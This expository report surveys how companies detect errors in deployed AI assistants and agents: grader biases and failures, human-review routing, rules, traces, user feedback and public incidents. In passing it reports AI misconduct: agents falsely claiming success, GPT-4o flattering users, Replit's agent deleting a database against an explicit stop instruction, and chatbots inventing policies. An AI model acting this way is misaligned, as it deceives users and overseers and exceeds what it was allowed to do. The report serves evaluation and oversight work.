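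The gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults in one batch. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while people confirmed 23 defects. Mistakes within a single reply, such as an invented statistic, were easier to catch than mistakes that developed over several messages. In one test, a customer asked what was in her cart, said she had just realised she was allergic to dairy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a grader has to connect the allergy with the items already in the cart. The grader had no safety criterion, so it recorded the problem under brand voice.

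The grader flagged many of the faults, writing suspected-bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations. In 114 of these, the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming the order, and the grader scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The notes had no effect because the company had connected the gate only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, so a better model wouldn't have fixed this. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing criteria and connecting them to the gate, but haven't tested how much that would help.

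The exact recall may not apply elsewhere. The conversations came from a program designed to include many difficult cases, and conversations with real customers would probably have contained more of the simple errors that the system catches. The human reviewers also missed defects. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other found 9, with 8 in common.

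Graders can also accept an agent's false account of what it has done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly reported success, such as a booking agent that says it made a reservation that isn't in the database. When each method could flag 5% of the runs, the best grader caught 6% of the false successes, barely better than picking runs at random. A much simpler program, trained on labelled runs to recognise word patterns that signal a false success, caught 51%. The paper found that the graders gave too much weight to the agents' confident language. The simpler program needs labelled failures to learn from, and when it flagged 10% of runs, half its flags were false alarms, so the paper recommends using it to choose which runs people should read.

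### Running the same grader twice

A grader is a language model, so it can give different verdicts on the same output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts in ten runs, with its randomness switched off. It gave the same verdict in every run on 80% of the prompts. Two runs disagreed on 6.4% of prompts on average, but all ten picked the same overall winner.

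*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found a larger effect in a comparison of two closely matched models. An identical rerun changed 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts but moved the total score by only about one point. Comparisons between closely matched models produce more borderline verdicts, so a grader that looks for clear policy violations should change its verdicts less often.

Some models also grade more consistently than others. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark the same Thai bar exam essays repeatedly. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

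Random variation in a grader's judgments largely cancels out in a weekly failure rate, but it can still cause the system to block a correct answer to an individual customer. A consistent grader can also be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake every time.

### Order, length and family resemblance

When a grader compares two answers, their order can affect which one it chooses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 graders and found that, on average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers swapped the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the grader. These graders had to choose a winner even when the summaries were about equally good, which probably increased the reversals.

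Order bias may be declining. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no order bias in any of its five graders from 2026, while the other two studies included older or smaller models. Order also matters less in production, where a grader usually judges one answer at a time.

Length bias has been more persistent, and all five of the 2026 graders showed it. In *PRIMEAPE*, graders chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for people. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so only the difference between these figures suggests bias, and it is fairly small. The bias could still mislead a team that rewrites its assistant's instructions to raise the grader's score, because a higher score may only mean that the assistant has become wordier.

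The evidence is more mixed on whether graders favour their own model or its relatives. *PRIMEAPE* found a preference of 5 to 11 percentage points in 9 of 12 pairings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own medical answers higher than other graders did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured themselves, 9 marked themselves down and 3 showed no meaningful bias either way.

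Models may seem to favour their own answers partly because they struggle with the task. A model that gets a maths problem wrong is likely to approve its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and it might approve the same answer from another model. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this, measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on one set of maths problems, but most models still showed a significant preference on a general-knowledge test.

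A grader from another company is a sensible precaution, but it still needs calibration. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed only modest leniency towards models from their own families. A badly worded criterion could easily do more harm than that leniency.

### Correct work that graders reject

Companies often show a grader the agent's account of how it reached its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect in 4,551 judgments and found that detailed accounts made graders reject more correct work. This differs from the worry that a confident account will persuade the grader to approve bad work.

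The five graders judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The grader saw four candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation that either met every requirement or broke exactly one. Every grader judged each recommendation four ways: with no account of the assistant's work, with a short summary, with a step-by-step description of each check, and with a description that also stressed that the assistant had verified a particular requirement. The researchers wrote these accounts from templates, so they don't record checks the assistant actually made.

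The graders caught at least 99% of the errors with every type of account. When the reviews didn't name the restaurants they described, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with either detailed account. The rate rose most for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% with no account to 96% with the most emphatic one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically significant.

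In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the graders cited the missing restaurant names. Once the names were added, the graders stopped giving this reason, and Qwen's false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 65% with the most emphatic account. But three of the five graders still rejected more correct work as the accounts became more detailed. They often treated a requirement as failed when no review explicitly confirmed that the restaurant met it.

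Chen and colleagues calculate that if half the recommendations were wrong, adding the detailed account would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 2% were wrong, as in the support example, a missed error would have to be more than 700 times as harmful.

The review that revealed each error was always on the screen, so the experiment can't show whether an agent's confident account would lead a grader to miss an error when that evidence is missing. The false reports of success in the previous study suggest that it might. A team should give its grader the relevant evidence, label what each piece refers to, and test whether leaving out the agent's own account improves the verdicts.

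### Sending doubtful outputs to people

Few companies can have people check every output, so some send only the doubtful ones to reviewers, a practice called routing. They can identify doubtful outputs from a grader's verdict, disagreement between repeated runs, or a confidence score. The system accepts outputs above a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a person.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested how much human review different agents would need. Sixteen agents answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each agent and the other half to test it. They calculated the reliability of the agent and reviewers together as:

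reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of review

The target accuracy was 76%, and an agent qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached that target. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of its accepted answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

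Across all 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person for review. Coarse scores also make comparisons between agents somewhat unreliable, because an agent may have no threshold near the target and so overshoot it. Qwen-3.7-Plus had more informative confidence scores than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but needed almost twice as much review.

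No people reviewed the cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. That is optimistic given how many errors the physicians in the previous experiments missed. Sonnet 5 would still have qualified if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would have qualified only if they were right at least 81% of the time. Reviewers also receive the hardest cases, so a company should measure their accuracy on those cases rather than on a typical sample.

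The study used the agents' own confidence, but a grader's uncertainty can also be useful. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four graders compare pairs of answers in both orders. A grader's first choice was right 60% to 69% of the time when both orders produced the same verdict, but only 47% to 51% of the time, about chance, when they didn't. Stated confidence is less dependable. In the restaurant experiment, Qwen's averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

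Teams that route flagged outputs to reviewers also need to check a random sample of the confident ones, as the insurance and cloud teams described earlier do. Suppose the support team reads all 650 flagged answers and another 100 from the 9,350 that passed. On a typical day, the sample has about a 35% chance of including at least one of the 40 missed errors, so the team should find roughly three a week. That is enough to reveal a recurring fault, and a sharp rise tells the team that the grader needs recalibrating.

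### Graders that gather evidence

A model grading a conversation can check whether a booking exists only if it has access to the booking database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews graders that carry out checks like this and use the results in their verdicts. According to an earlier version of the survey, graders of code run the program and its tests, while graders of factual or mathematical answers use search engines, calculations in Python or software that checks formal proofs.

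For the coffee-ordering agent, such a grader could retrieve the cart before and after each message and compare it with what the customer asked for. It would have the evidence to catch an item the agent added by mistake, but it would still need a grading criterion that covers such errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate grader that read the whole record might have caught many of these errors. However, the analyst was a language model like the agents, and it had the advantage of knowing that every run had failed.

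So far there is limited evidence that graders improve overall when they gather more information before judging. You et al. compared five such graders on three benchmarks and describe the gains as "uneven". The benchmarks mostly tested whether graders pick the answers people prefer, so they may understate the benefit when a grader needs to look something up.

The extra checks also cost money and take time. If an ordinary verdict costs 1 cent and one with several lookups costs 20 cents, grading 10,000 answers a day costs $100 without lookups or $2,000 with them. A customer in a live chat won't wait a minute for a grader to search several databases, but the delay hardly matters for a refund that the company pays overnight. The support team could use the cheaper grader on ordinary answers and save the lookups for replies that report a booking, payment or cancellation. The grader's lookup tools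 should have read-only access.

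## What do rules, logs and user complaints reveal?

Fixed rules reliably catch errors that programmers can define exactly, such as a refund larger than the order. Logs help engineers find the cause of an error once someone has noticed it. Users notice some errors that rules and tests miss. Their complaints were the first sign of several faults that made AI products from Anthropic and OpenAI worse in 2025 and 2026. But few users complain, and they don't report wrong answers that they believe.

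### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a short piece of ordinary code that gives the same verdict every time. Suppose the support assistant issues refunds by sending the payment software an order number, an amount and a reason. The company could apply these rules before any money moves:

| Rule | Example of an error it stops |
|---|---|
| The amount must be a number. | "About $40" |
| The reason must be on the company's list. | An invented "loyalty refund" |
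| The amount can't exceed the payment in the order database. | $400 back on a $40 order |
| The order must belong to the customer who is logged in. | A refund to the wrong person |
| A manager must approve any refund over $100. | A large refund that nobody has seen |

Rules like these cost almost nothing to run and rarely raise false alarms, but they don't test whether the customer deserves the refund. If she kept the shoes and the assistant refunds all $40, the payment passes every rule in the table. The company could stop this error by also requiring a warehouse record of the return, but a database lookup can't determine whether a reply to an upset customer left out something important.

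The manager's approval is a permission limit, which reduces the damage from errors but doesn't identify them. The payment software has to enforce the limit, because the model may not follow it if it is only written in the assistant's instructions.

Rules can also catch some strange failures in the model's writing. In August 2025 a server fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into Claude's English answers. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process only after the fault had reached users, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy of the company's account.

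### Why code is easier to check, and what tests miss

Coding agents can use far stricter checks than a support assistant can, because code can be compiled and run, unlike a letter to a customer. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the machine, rejects code that breaks the language's grammar. A test runs the code on an input with a known answer. For example, if a shop allows returns for 30 days, a function that calculates the deadline should turn 3 March into 2 April. The agent can run the test itself, read any failure and try again.

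Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. The bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated changes, an internal experiment and a change to how the product displayed reasoning, also hid it from Anthropic's engineers. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff who tried the product were therefore using a slightly different version from the one customers had.

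Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the company already knew the code contained a bug, and it doesn't report how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged.

A fault in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lasted much longer. Fitch, an outside developer, traces it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security change shipped on 1 October 2025. The change altered environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) for the programs that Codex launched. The fault produced no obvious error message and appeared only in the released version, on computers with certain settings. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day.

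### What a trace shows

Suppose a customer asks about the refund for order 5512, and the assistant wrongly tells her that she isn't due one. An engineer opens the trace:

| Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model calls the order lookup with the number 5521. |
| 2 | The lookup returns another of her orders, which she hasn't sent back. |
| 3 | The search returns the current refund page. |
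| 4 | The model replies that no refund is due. |

The engineer works backwards from the reply. It follows from the order and the refund page, the page is correct, and the lookup returned the right data for the number it received. The earliest error is in step 1, where the model swapped two digits of the order number. She can confirm this by re-running the remaining steps with the right number. She can then add a rule that any order number in a lookup must appear in the customer's messages. If she had seen only the final reply, she might have rewritten the refund page instead.

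A trace should also record which model and which version of the instructions produced the answer. In February 2026, a Codex user noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different. The user had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex, but reported in the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that the logs showed GPT-5.2 had responded.

The refund trace would not set off an ordinary alarm, because every tool call succeeded and the customer got a quick reply. Software can count failed requests automatically, but someone has to define what worse work looks like before software can count it. This is why companies fix outages much faster than bad answers. On 4 March 2026, requests to several of OpenAI's models began to fail or slow down, and the company restored service in about 30 minutes. On the same day, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default,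 which made its work worse, and did not reverse the change until 7 April.

Logs are very useful once someone knows what to look for. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. A later analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward that favoured metaphors about such creatures. It removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too, so OpenAI had to suppress it with an instruction.

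The goblins were mostly harmless, and the word is distinctive enough to count easily. Word counts can miss a more serious error, such as a support assistant starting to misstate return deadlines, because the assistant still uses the same words as before.

### Signals from users

Customers can report an error directly by complaining or pressing a thumbs-down button. They also give indirect signals when they rephrase a question, ask to speak to a person, abandon a task or edit a draft. These signals require nothing extra from the customer, and Langfuse's *User Feedback*, the documentation for a tool that stores traces, notes that they are more plentiful than ratings.

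Companies rarely publish how many answers their users rate. Two posts on the engineering blog tianpan.co give figures, but neither shows data to support them. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) says that in most deployments fewer than 1% of users ever click a rating button, while *Human Feedback Latency* (2026) says users rate 1% to 3% of interactions. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the few people who give ratings use the product far more than everyone else.

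The ratings might reveal little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a quarter of the customers who get one of the support assistant's 200 wrong answers notice the error, and a tenth of those who notice press thumbs-down. Suppose also that 0.5% of customers who get a correct answer press thumbs-down because the reply was slow or they disliked the policy.

| Illustrative figures for one day | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
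|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 200 | 9,800 |
| Errors that the customer notices | 50 | none |
| Thumbs-down | 5 | 49 |

The company gets 54 thumbs-down a day, of which 5 concern real errors. If the assistant's errors doubled to 400 a day, the total would rise only to about 58. Normal daily variation would be larger than that increase, so the company would need about four weeks of ratings to detect the change reliably. *Human Feedback Latency* gives a similar delay of 30 to 100 days for a product with 1,000 daily users.

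A single complaint can still help a company find other wrong answers if it investigates. Suppose one of the five customers was told the wrong deadline because of an outdated help page. An engineer can open that customer's trace, identify the page, and search for every other answer that used it. The company can then correct those answers, including the ones that customers believed.

Ratings reveal some errors better than others. *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that people press thumbs-down after a total failure, such as an incoherent reply, but seldom report missing context. This is plausible, though the post offers more argument than measurement. Langfuse adds that some bad ratings concern speed or tone, so a team should read a sample before treating them as errors.

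Indirect signals are more common but harder to interpret. A customer may rephrase her question because the answer was wrong or because she forgot to mention something. Some customers ask for a human agent before the assistant has said anything. A customer who closes the chat may have given up or got what she needed. Edits to drafts are ambiguous too, since many physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment edited dangerous replies without fixing the danger.

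Software can log button clicks automatically, but repeated questions are harder to log because they can be recognized only from their wording. Langfuse suggests using a model grader to look for signs like this in conversations. A company can also look for customers who contact it again about the same order within a few weeks. That would reveal some errors that customers believed at first, such as a promise of a refund that never arrived.

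### Gradual release

User signals are more informative when a company can compare two versions of its system running at the same time. A gradual release like Nubank's allows this if the company picks the first users at random. It can then withdraw the new version if those users fare worse than everyone else.

Suppose the support team sends 5% of its traffic, or 500 questions a day, to a new version that is wrong 4% of the time instead of 2%. That version will give about 20 wrong answers a day, compared with 400 if every customer had it. The team won't see the problem in the ratings, because at the rates in the earlier example either version would get about three thumbs-down a day. But reviewers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference if they read about 1,100 answers from each version and recognised every error. Collecting those answers would take a little over two days,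 and reading them would take about 18 hours at 30 seconds each.

A comparison can also favour the worse version if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its offline evaluations also generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy.

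The first warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

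A longer trial might not have helped, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also trained the update with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward, and believes this probably made the flattery worse. A model trained to get good ratings may well get them without giving better answers. The GPT-4o ratings measured something closer to how much people enjoyed the answers, although Databricks' *Collect user feedback*, the documentation for another monitoring tool, describes feedback as "ground truth about your application's performance".

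OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block a launch based on testers' judgment, even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give feedback.

Withdrawing a bad version can also go wrong. OpenAI once restored service after an outage by undoing a faulty configuration change, but a bug in its release software let an automated process reapply the change, causing a second outage. A rollback also doesn't reverse what the bad version has already done. If an assistant has promised 50 customers free postage, the company still has to find those customers in its records and decide whether to pay the postage.

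### Faults that tests missed at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed public accounts of missed faults come from the companies that provide the models. After a serious fault, some of them publish a post-mortem, which explains what went wrong and why they didn't catch it sooner. These are the main faults, with the dates from the companies' accounts and, for the last row, from Fitch:

| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
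|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o too flattering | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude's most probable words dropped | 26 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 10 |
| Claude Code reasoning reduced | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code reasoning forgotten | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
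| Claude Code replies kept too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |
| Codex environment variables altered | 1 October 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 100 |

#### Claude, August and September 2025

Users noticed these faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. The routing fault at first sent only 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. If Sonnet 4 normally failed at 20% of tasks and the misrouted requests failed twice as often, the overall failure rate would have risen to just 20.16%, far too small a change for most evaluations to detect. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server,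 so some users had a consistently bad experience while others saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic's engineers had trouble tracing the complaints to a cause because three faults were producing different symptoms on different hardware, and the company had no clear way to match online complaints with recent changes to its systems. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from freely reading conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits users' detailed reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

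The dropped-words fault came from a fast, approximate method that Anthropic used to discard improbable words before the system draws each word. In certain conditions, the method discarded the most probable word instead. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

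Anthropic switched to an exact method, developed more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the company for relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He has a point, because a test could check whether the code picks the most probable word. But it would have caught the fault only if it ran under the particular conditions that triggered it.

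#### Codex, October 2025

Public complaints led OpenAI's Codex team to investigate, although neither its own use of the product nor its main measures showed a problem. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that had processed it (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

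The team found several small problems and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, which was also partly visible in how often users came back to the product. Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly to save space. A bug in less than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which the team confirmed by matching it with users' reports. OpenAI removed the older hardware, moved its staff onto the same setup as customers and created a permanent team to monitor quality. The team still missed the environment-variable fault, which had shipped a month earlier and remained for another ten weeks.

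#### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints stemmed from three changes that got past Anthropic's checks in different ways. One change reduced how much the agent reasoned. Tests had correctly shown that this would make it slightly less capable, and Anthropic judged the extra speed worth it, but users disagreed. Anthropic missed the bug that made the agent forget things because staff weren't using quite the same product as customers.

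The third change was an instruction to keep final replies under 100 words unless a task needed more. It had passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions one line at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic hadn't run that evaluation before release. It now runs a broad set for every change to these instructions, has promised more gradual rollouts, and wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

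One customer had already done much of the investigation. According to rentierdigital.xyz's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, an AI director at the chip company AMD published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic acted sooner than that, reversing the reasoning change five days after the analysis and fixing the bug three days after that, but customers didn't know. Fortune (2026) reports that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

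Users probably find faults before tests do less often than these cases suggest, because companies usually don't write a post-mortem when a test catches a fault before release. The users in these cases were also unusually likely to notice faults, since many were programmers who could see within minutes whether the code worked, and there were enough of them to compare experiences online. A regional insurer's customers, for example, are unlikely to notice that its chatbot has become slightly worse at explaining policy exclusions.

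### When a provider changes the model

Most companies build on another company's model, and a change to that model can break a product whose own code hasn't changed. Suppose a shoe shop's assistant must label each refund request "approve" or "refuse", and a rule rejects any other label. If a new version of the model writes "approved" instead, the rule rejects every approval and the shop finds out within minutes. But the rule won't catch a new version that approves refunds without checking with the customer that the shoes are unworn, and the shop may not find out until it inspects the returned shoes.

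The new version may cause this kind of trouble even if it is better overall, because the business adjusted its instructions to suit the old version. For example, the instruction "be brief" might stop a wordy model from rambling but make a concise one leave out a deadline.

A model can change while keeping the same name. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the model would become more reliable with facts and give more focused answers under the same name. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed the same in two other OpenAI products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. An employee who tested a prompt in ChatGPT could therefore get different results from a colleague who used the same prompt in Codex.

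A model's speed can change as well as its quality. In the forum post *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a user at a pharmaceutical company reports preparing a demonstration for management in which each step took two minutes. OpenAI released an update the day before the presentation, and the steps then took 20 minutes. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish that the update caused the slowdown.

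If a provider offers dated versions of a model, a company can keep using one until it has tested the next. This protects it from deliberate updates but not from faults in the provider's servers. In August 2025, for example, a customer could have requested the same Claude model as the week before and received worse answers. A company can try to detect such faults by sending the same few hundred test questions to the live model every day and comparing the scores with earlier ones. Small faults will still go unnoticed, because one day's answers to 300 questions can't reliably reveal a drop of one or two percentage points.

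## Who found the errors in publicly known incidents?

In each of the ten incidents compared below, someone outside the company noticed the error first. Customers noticed the mistakes made by chatbots and agents. An academic, a news outlet and GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found the errors in consultants' reports. These cases don't show that outsiders find most errors, because companies rarely announce the ones they catch themselves.

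| Incident | What was wrong | Known review | Who found it | Time in public | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot (ruling in 2024) | Invented refund rule | None known | Customer | Private chat | Refused the claim, then lost at a tribunal |
| DPD chatbot (2024) | Swore and insulted DPD | None known | Customer | Private chat | Switched off the AI |
| Cursor support assistant (2025) | Invented login policy | None known | Customers | Private replies | Denied that the policy existed |
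| Replit agent (2025) | Deleted a live database | Customer had forbidden changes | Customer | Private project | Apologised and added a safeguard |
| Deloitte, Australia (2025) | Invented references and quotation | Firm calls for human review of AI output | Academic | Under a month | Corrected the report and refunded part of the fee |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland (2025) | Invented academic papers | Not disclosed | News outlet | Six months | Revised the report |
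| EY Canada (2026) | Invented or untraceable sources | Three named authors, two of them partners | GPTZero | About six months | Withdrew the report |
| KPMG (2026) | False case studies, altered citations | Rules on human oversight and source checks | GPTZero | Eight months | Withdrew the report |
| PwC Middle East (2026) | Unsupported claims, four invented citations | Quality-control process | GPTZero | Up to 21 months | Updated some citations |
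| Accenture and IE University (2026) | Faulty citations, unsupported claims | Not disclosed | GPTZero | At least ten months | Blamed human error and promised a corrected version |

### Errors that customers noticed

Jake Moffatt learned only when Air Canada refused to pay that its chatbot had invented the bereavement rule. Customers of Cursor, an AI code editor, discovered an invented rule sooner because it affected many people who talk to one another online. In 2025, Cursor's support assistant told several customers that a new policy limited them to one device. They complained on internet forums, where the company replied that it had no such policy. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to the AI Incident Database, whose file on the case includes Newser's *A Big Problem for AI* (2025).

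In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a frustrated customer of the delivery company DPD, tested its chatbot and got it to swear at him and write a poem about its own uselessness. DPD blamed a system update and disabled the AI at once, according to Datbot, a chatbot vendor. A tester inside DPD could have tried the same prompts before customers did.

Some errors take even less effort to find. The research firm Forrester points to a Washington State telephone line whose Spanish option spoke English with a Spanish accent. Anyone who tried that option once would have noticed. Forrester's analysts have also had a series of calls about organisations that launched agents without testing them.

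Replit's agent, which builds software for its users, wiped a customer's live database in July 2025 (Ellison, 2026, *Enterprise AI Failure Modes Have Shifted. Hallucinations Are No Longer the Problem*). The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to stop making changes, but nothing in the software enforced his instruction. Replit apologised and began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

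### Deloitte's refunded report

Deloitte Australia spent about six months reviewing the computer system that the Australian government uses to penalise welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations agreed to pay A$440,000 for the review and published it in July 2025.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the Deloitte report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He told the Associated Press that he "instantaneously knew" something was wrong (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). A reader unfamiliar with Burton Crawford's work would have had no reason to question the citation.

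Neither Deloitte, which wrote the report, nor the department that published it had noticed the errors before Rudge alerted journalists. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, sent one journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for a response the same day. The Finance Department also learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

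Deloitte's corrected version appeared on 3 October. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that the new version removed a dozen references to two reports that Burton Crawford never wrote, two references to a made-up report attributed to a Swedish professor, and a quotation from nonexistent paragraphs of a court judgment. The new version also disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o through a system licensed by the department.

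The invented sources look very much like hallucinations, and Rudge called the disclosure a confession. In its internal review, Deloitte blamed human error and reached no conclusion about whether misuse of AI had caused the problems. These explanations could both be true if a person failed to check what the model wrote.

Deloitte and the department said the corrections did not affect the recommendations. Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. A false footnote suggests that nobody compared the finding with its source, though it doesn't prove that the finding is wrong.

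Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the price, and apologised to the head of DEWR in a letter dated 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). DEWR's page for the corrected report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists another round of corrections on 3 February 2026.

In November 2025, The Independent, a local news outlet, exposed false citations in a second Deloitte report, a 526-page study of the health workforce in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The provincial government had released the report in May. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte had used made-up academic papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, so the errors affected the analysis as well as the footnotes.

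### EY Canada and the disputed count

GPTZero searched for errors with software it built to collect public reports from large consulting firms and test whether their citations match anything online. Its series of articles about the results, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, began with a 44-page EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes such as air miles. EY had published the report in late 2025 and named two partners and a senior manager as its authors. EY removed the report after GPTZero published its findings on 14 May 2026, and said it had not written the report for a client.

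Press accounts differ on how many citations were bad. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that 16 of the 27 references were hallucinated. Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* describes the same 16 more loosely, as fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages. Information Age and National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* both put the share above 70%.

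According to the business magazine Raconteur, GPTZero said that another four citations "may not exist online". Counting these probably explains the gap, since 20 out of 27 is 74%. The press also quotes a figure of 72%, but this is GPTZero's estimate of AI involvement in the text, not the share of false citations.

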